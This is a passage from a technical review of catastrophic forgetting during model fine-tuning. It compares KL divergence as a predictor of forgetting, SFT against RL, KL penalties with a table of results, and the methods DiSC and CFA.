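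A small KL on old inputs protects old performance, but a large KL doesn't always mean the model has forgotten, because it can word its answers differently and still be right. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They defined KL on the tasks used to test retention, and their RL model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model despite having a larger KL. It also kept more of the attention heads (components inside the encoder, unrelated to the output head) that the original model relied on, 68% against 52%. But they identified those heads with chemistry questions, which were the new task, so the percentages provide little direct evidence about the mechanisms behind old abilities. They also tested only one model and started its RL training from the SFT model, so the two methods had different starting points.

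### Why the choice of inputs could reconcile the results

In the approximation KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ for small weight changes δ, the Fisher matrix F depends on the inputs, so it differs between new and old ones. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, use a "transfer coefficient" to connect what happens on one set of inputs with what happens on another. Written for KL, it is

κ = largest value of (δᵀF_old δ) / (δᵀF_new δ), over the directions in which training moves the weights

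To this approximation, the KL on old inputs is at most κ times the KL on new ones.

Suppose a model has two weights, and one training run changes only the first by one unit while another changes only the second by one unit. The first run has a KL of 0.5 nats on new inputs and 0.25 on old ones. The second has a KL of 0.005 nats on new inputs and 0.5 on old ones, which is a hundredth of the first run's KL on new inputs but twice its KL on old ones. If every run moved the weights in the same proportions, the two KLs would rise and fall together, and either one would predict forgetting.

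The ParityMNIST runs all used one small network and one new task, so their updates may well have pointed in similar directions, which would explain the close fit. The ratio is likely to vary across different tasks, models and training methods. Padmanabhan and colleagues, for example, pooled ordinary fine-tuning with methods that rewrite the documents or train only a small set of add-on weights. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies reports the KL on both old and new inputs for the same runs.

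The familiarity of the new task also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues had already trained their network on the digit task before the second stage. Kumar and colleagues trained a similar network on clothing alone and then used GRPO to teach it the digits, and its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. Learning an unfamiliar task requires a larger minimum KL, even with RL, and Luo and colleagues deliberately used unfamiliar tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) likewise found that on-policy RL alone did not prevent forgetting in robot models. Retention also required a large pre-trained model and training restricted to a small set of add-on weights.

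Whichever inputs KL is measured on, there are exceptions to its link with forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), an SFT model and a model that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers had drifted almost equally far, by 0.01093 and 0.01092 on a measure of distance between generated texts. But the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance, while the other retained 95%. The experiment was small and the measure was not KL, but the result illustrates how models can drift equally far and forget different amounts.

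### Prediction and the effect of a penalty

Even if KL from the earlier model predicts forgetting, penalising it may not be a good way to limit forgetting. Raising the learning rate, for instance, can increase both KL and forgetting, so the two would be correlated across runs even if neither caused the other. A penalty that does reduce forgetting may do so by slowing all learning. Testing whether the penalty helps requires comparing runs that differ only in the penalty, and measuring how much the model learned in each.

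Chen and colleagues switched off a KL penalty in on-policy training, which already keeps the model close to where it started. The penalty had little left to prevent, so the small effect doesn't show that KL is irrelevant. SFT is a harder test because it moves models further. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.1 to ordinary fine-tuning, and the results varied by model and data set. The table gives three of their eight cases, in percent. The first two columns of scores show performance before training, after plain fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the penalty. The last column shows accuracy on the new facts without and with the penalty.

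| Model and documents | Instruction following | Maths | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, news | 72.7 / 64.4 / 70.0 | 37.2 / 23.9 / 36.2 | 44.6 / 37.4 |
| Qwen 7B, news | 80.7 / 65.8 / 69.8 | 49.9 / 24.5 / 27.6 | 40.9 / 40.1 |
| Llama 8B, biomedical | 85.3 / 85.3 / 80.7 | 20.9 / 17.0 / 13.4 | 80.8 / 81.3 |

The penalty prevented most of the forgetting in the first case, but the model learned fewer facts. In the second case, it made little difference to forgetting or learning, and in the third, the model forgot more with the penalty than without it. Using the same β for every model may be part of the problem. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a strong KL penalty almost eliminated both forgetting and learning. With β = 0.001, the model forgot substantially less than with standard fine-tuning and learned slightly more.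 Combining the penalty with replay gave the best results.

Changing what the model learns from can work better than adding a penalty. The oracle labels did this for digits, and on-policy data do it for language models. This fits the mixture analysis of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, in which the target determines whether old behaviour survives. DiSC, which Padmanabhan and colleagues propose, applies the idea to documents. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, predicts a sentence after reading the text before it. The student, the model in training, predicts the same sentence without that text and learns by minimising KL(teacher‖student). The target therefore contains the new information but otherwise comes from the old model.

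Qwen 7B answered 44.2% of questions about the news stories correctly after learning them with DiSC, and 36.3% after ordinary fine-tuning at a learning rate chosen to limit forgetting in the same way. The two methods' scores differed by no more than about a point on instruction following and on maths.

Kumar and colleagues' method, CFA, also penalises differences between the old and new models' predictions, but it compares them on sequences of random tokens, unrelated to any ability the model should keep. Instead of the KL, it measures the difference between the average embeddings of the predicted tokens, so swapping a word for a close synonym adds little to the penalty. With enough random sequences, this worked at least as well as using a curated set of real examples.

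Kumar and colleagues judged CFA by its worst result on any benchmark, because severe losses had not shown up in averages. After RL on a single task, one model's score for counting objects in pictures fell by up to 67%, while its scores for science and reasoning rose. Across three tasks and three model sizes, CFA's largest relative loss on any benchmark was between 0.1% and 9.1%. Every other method they tested, including GRPO with a KL penalty on new inputs, lost at least 36% on some benchmark. They also derive that random inputs can prevent incidental damage to unrelated abilities, but that protecting an ability close to the new task requires inputs that involve it.
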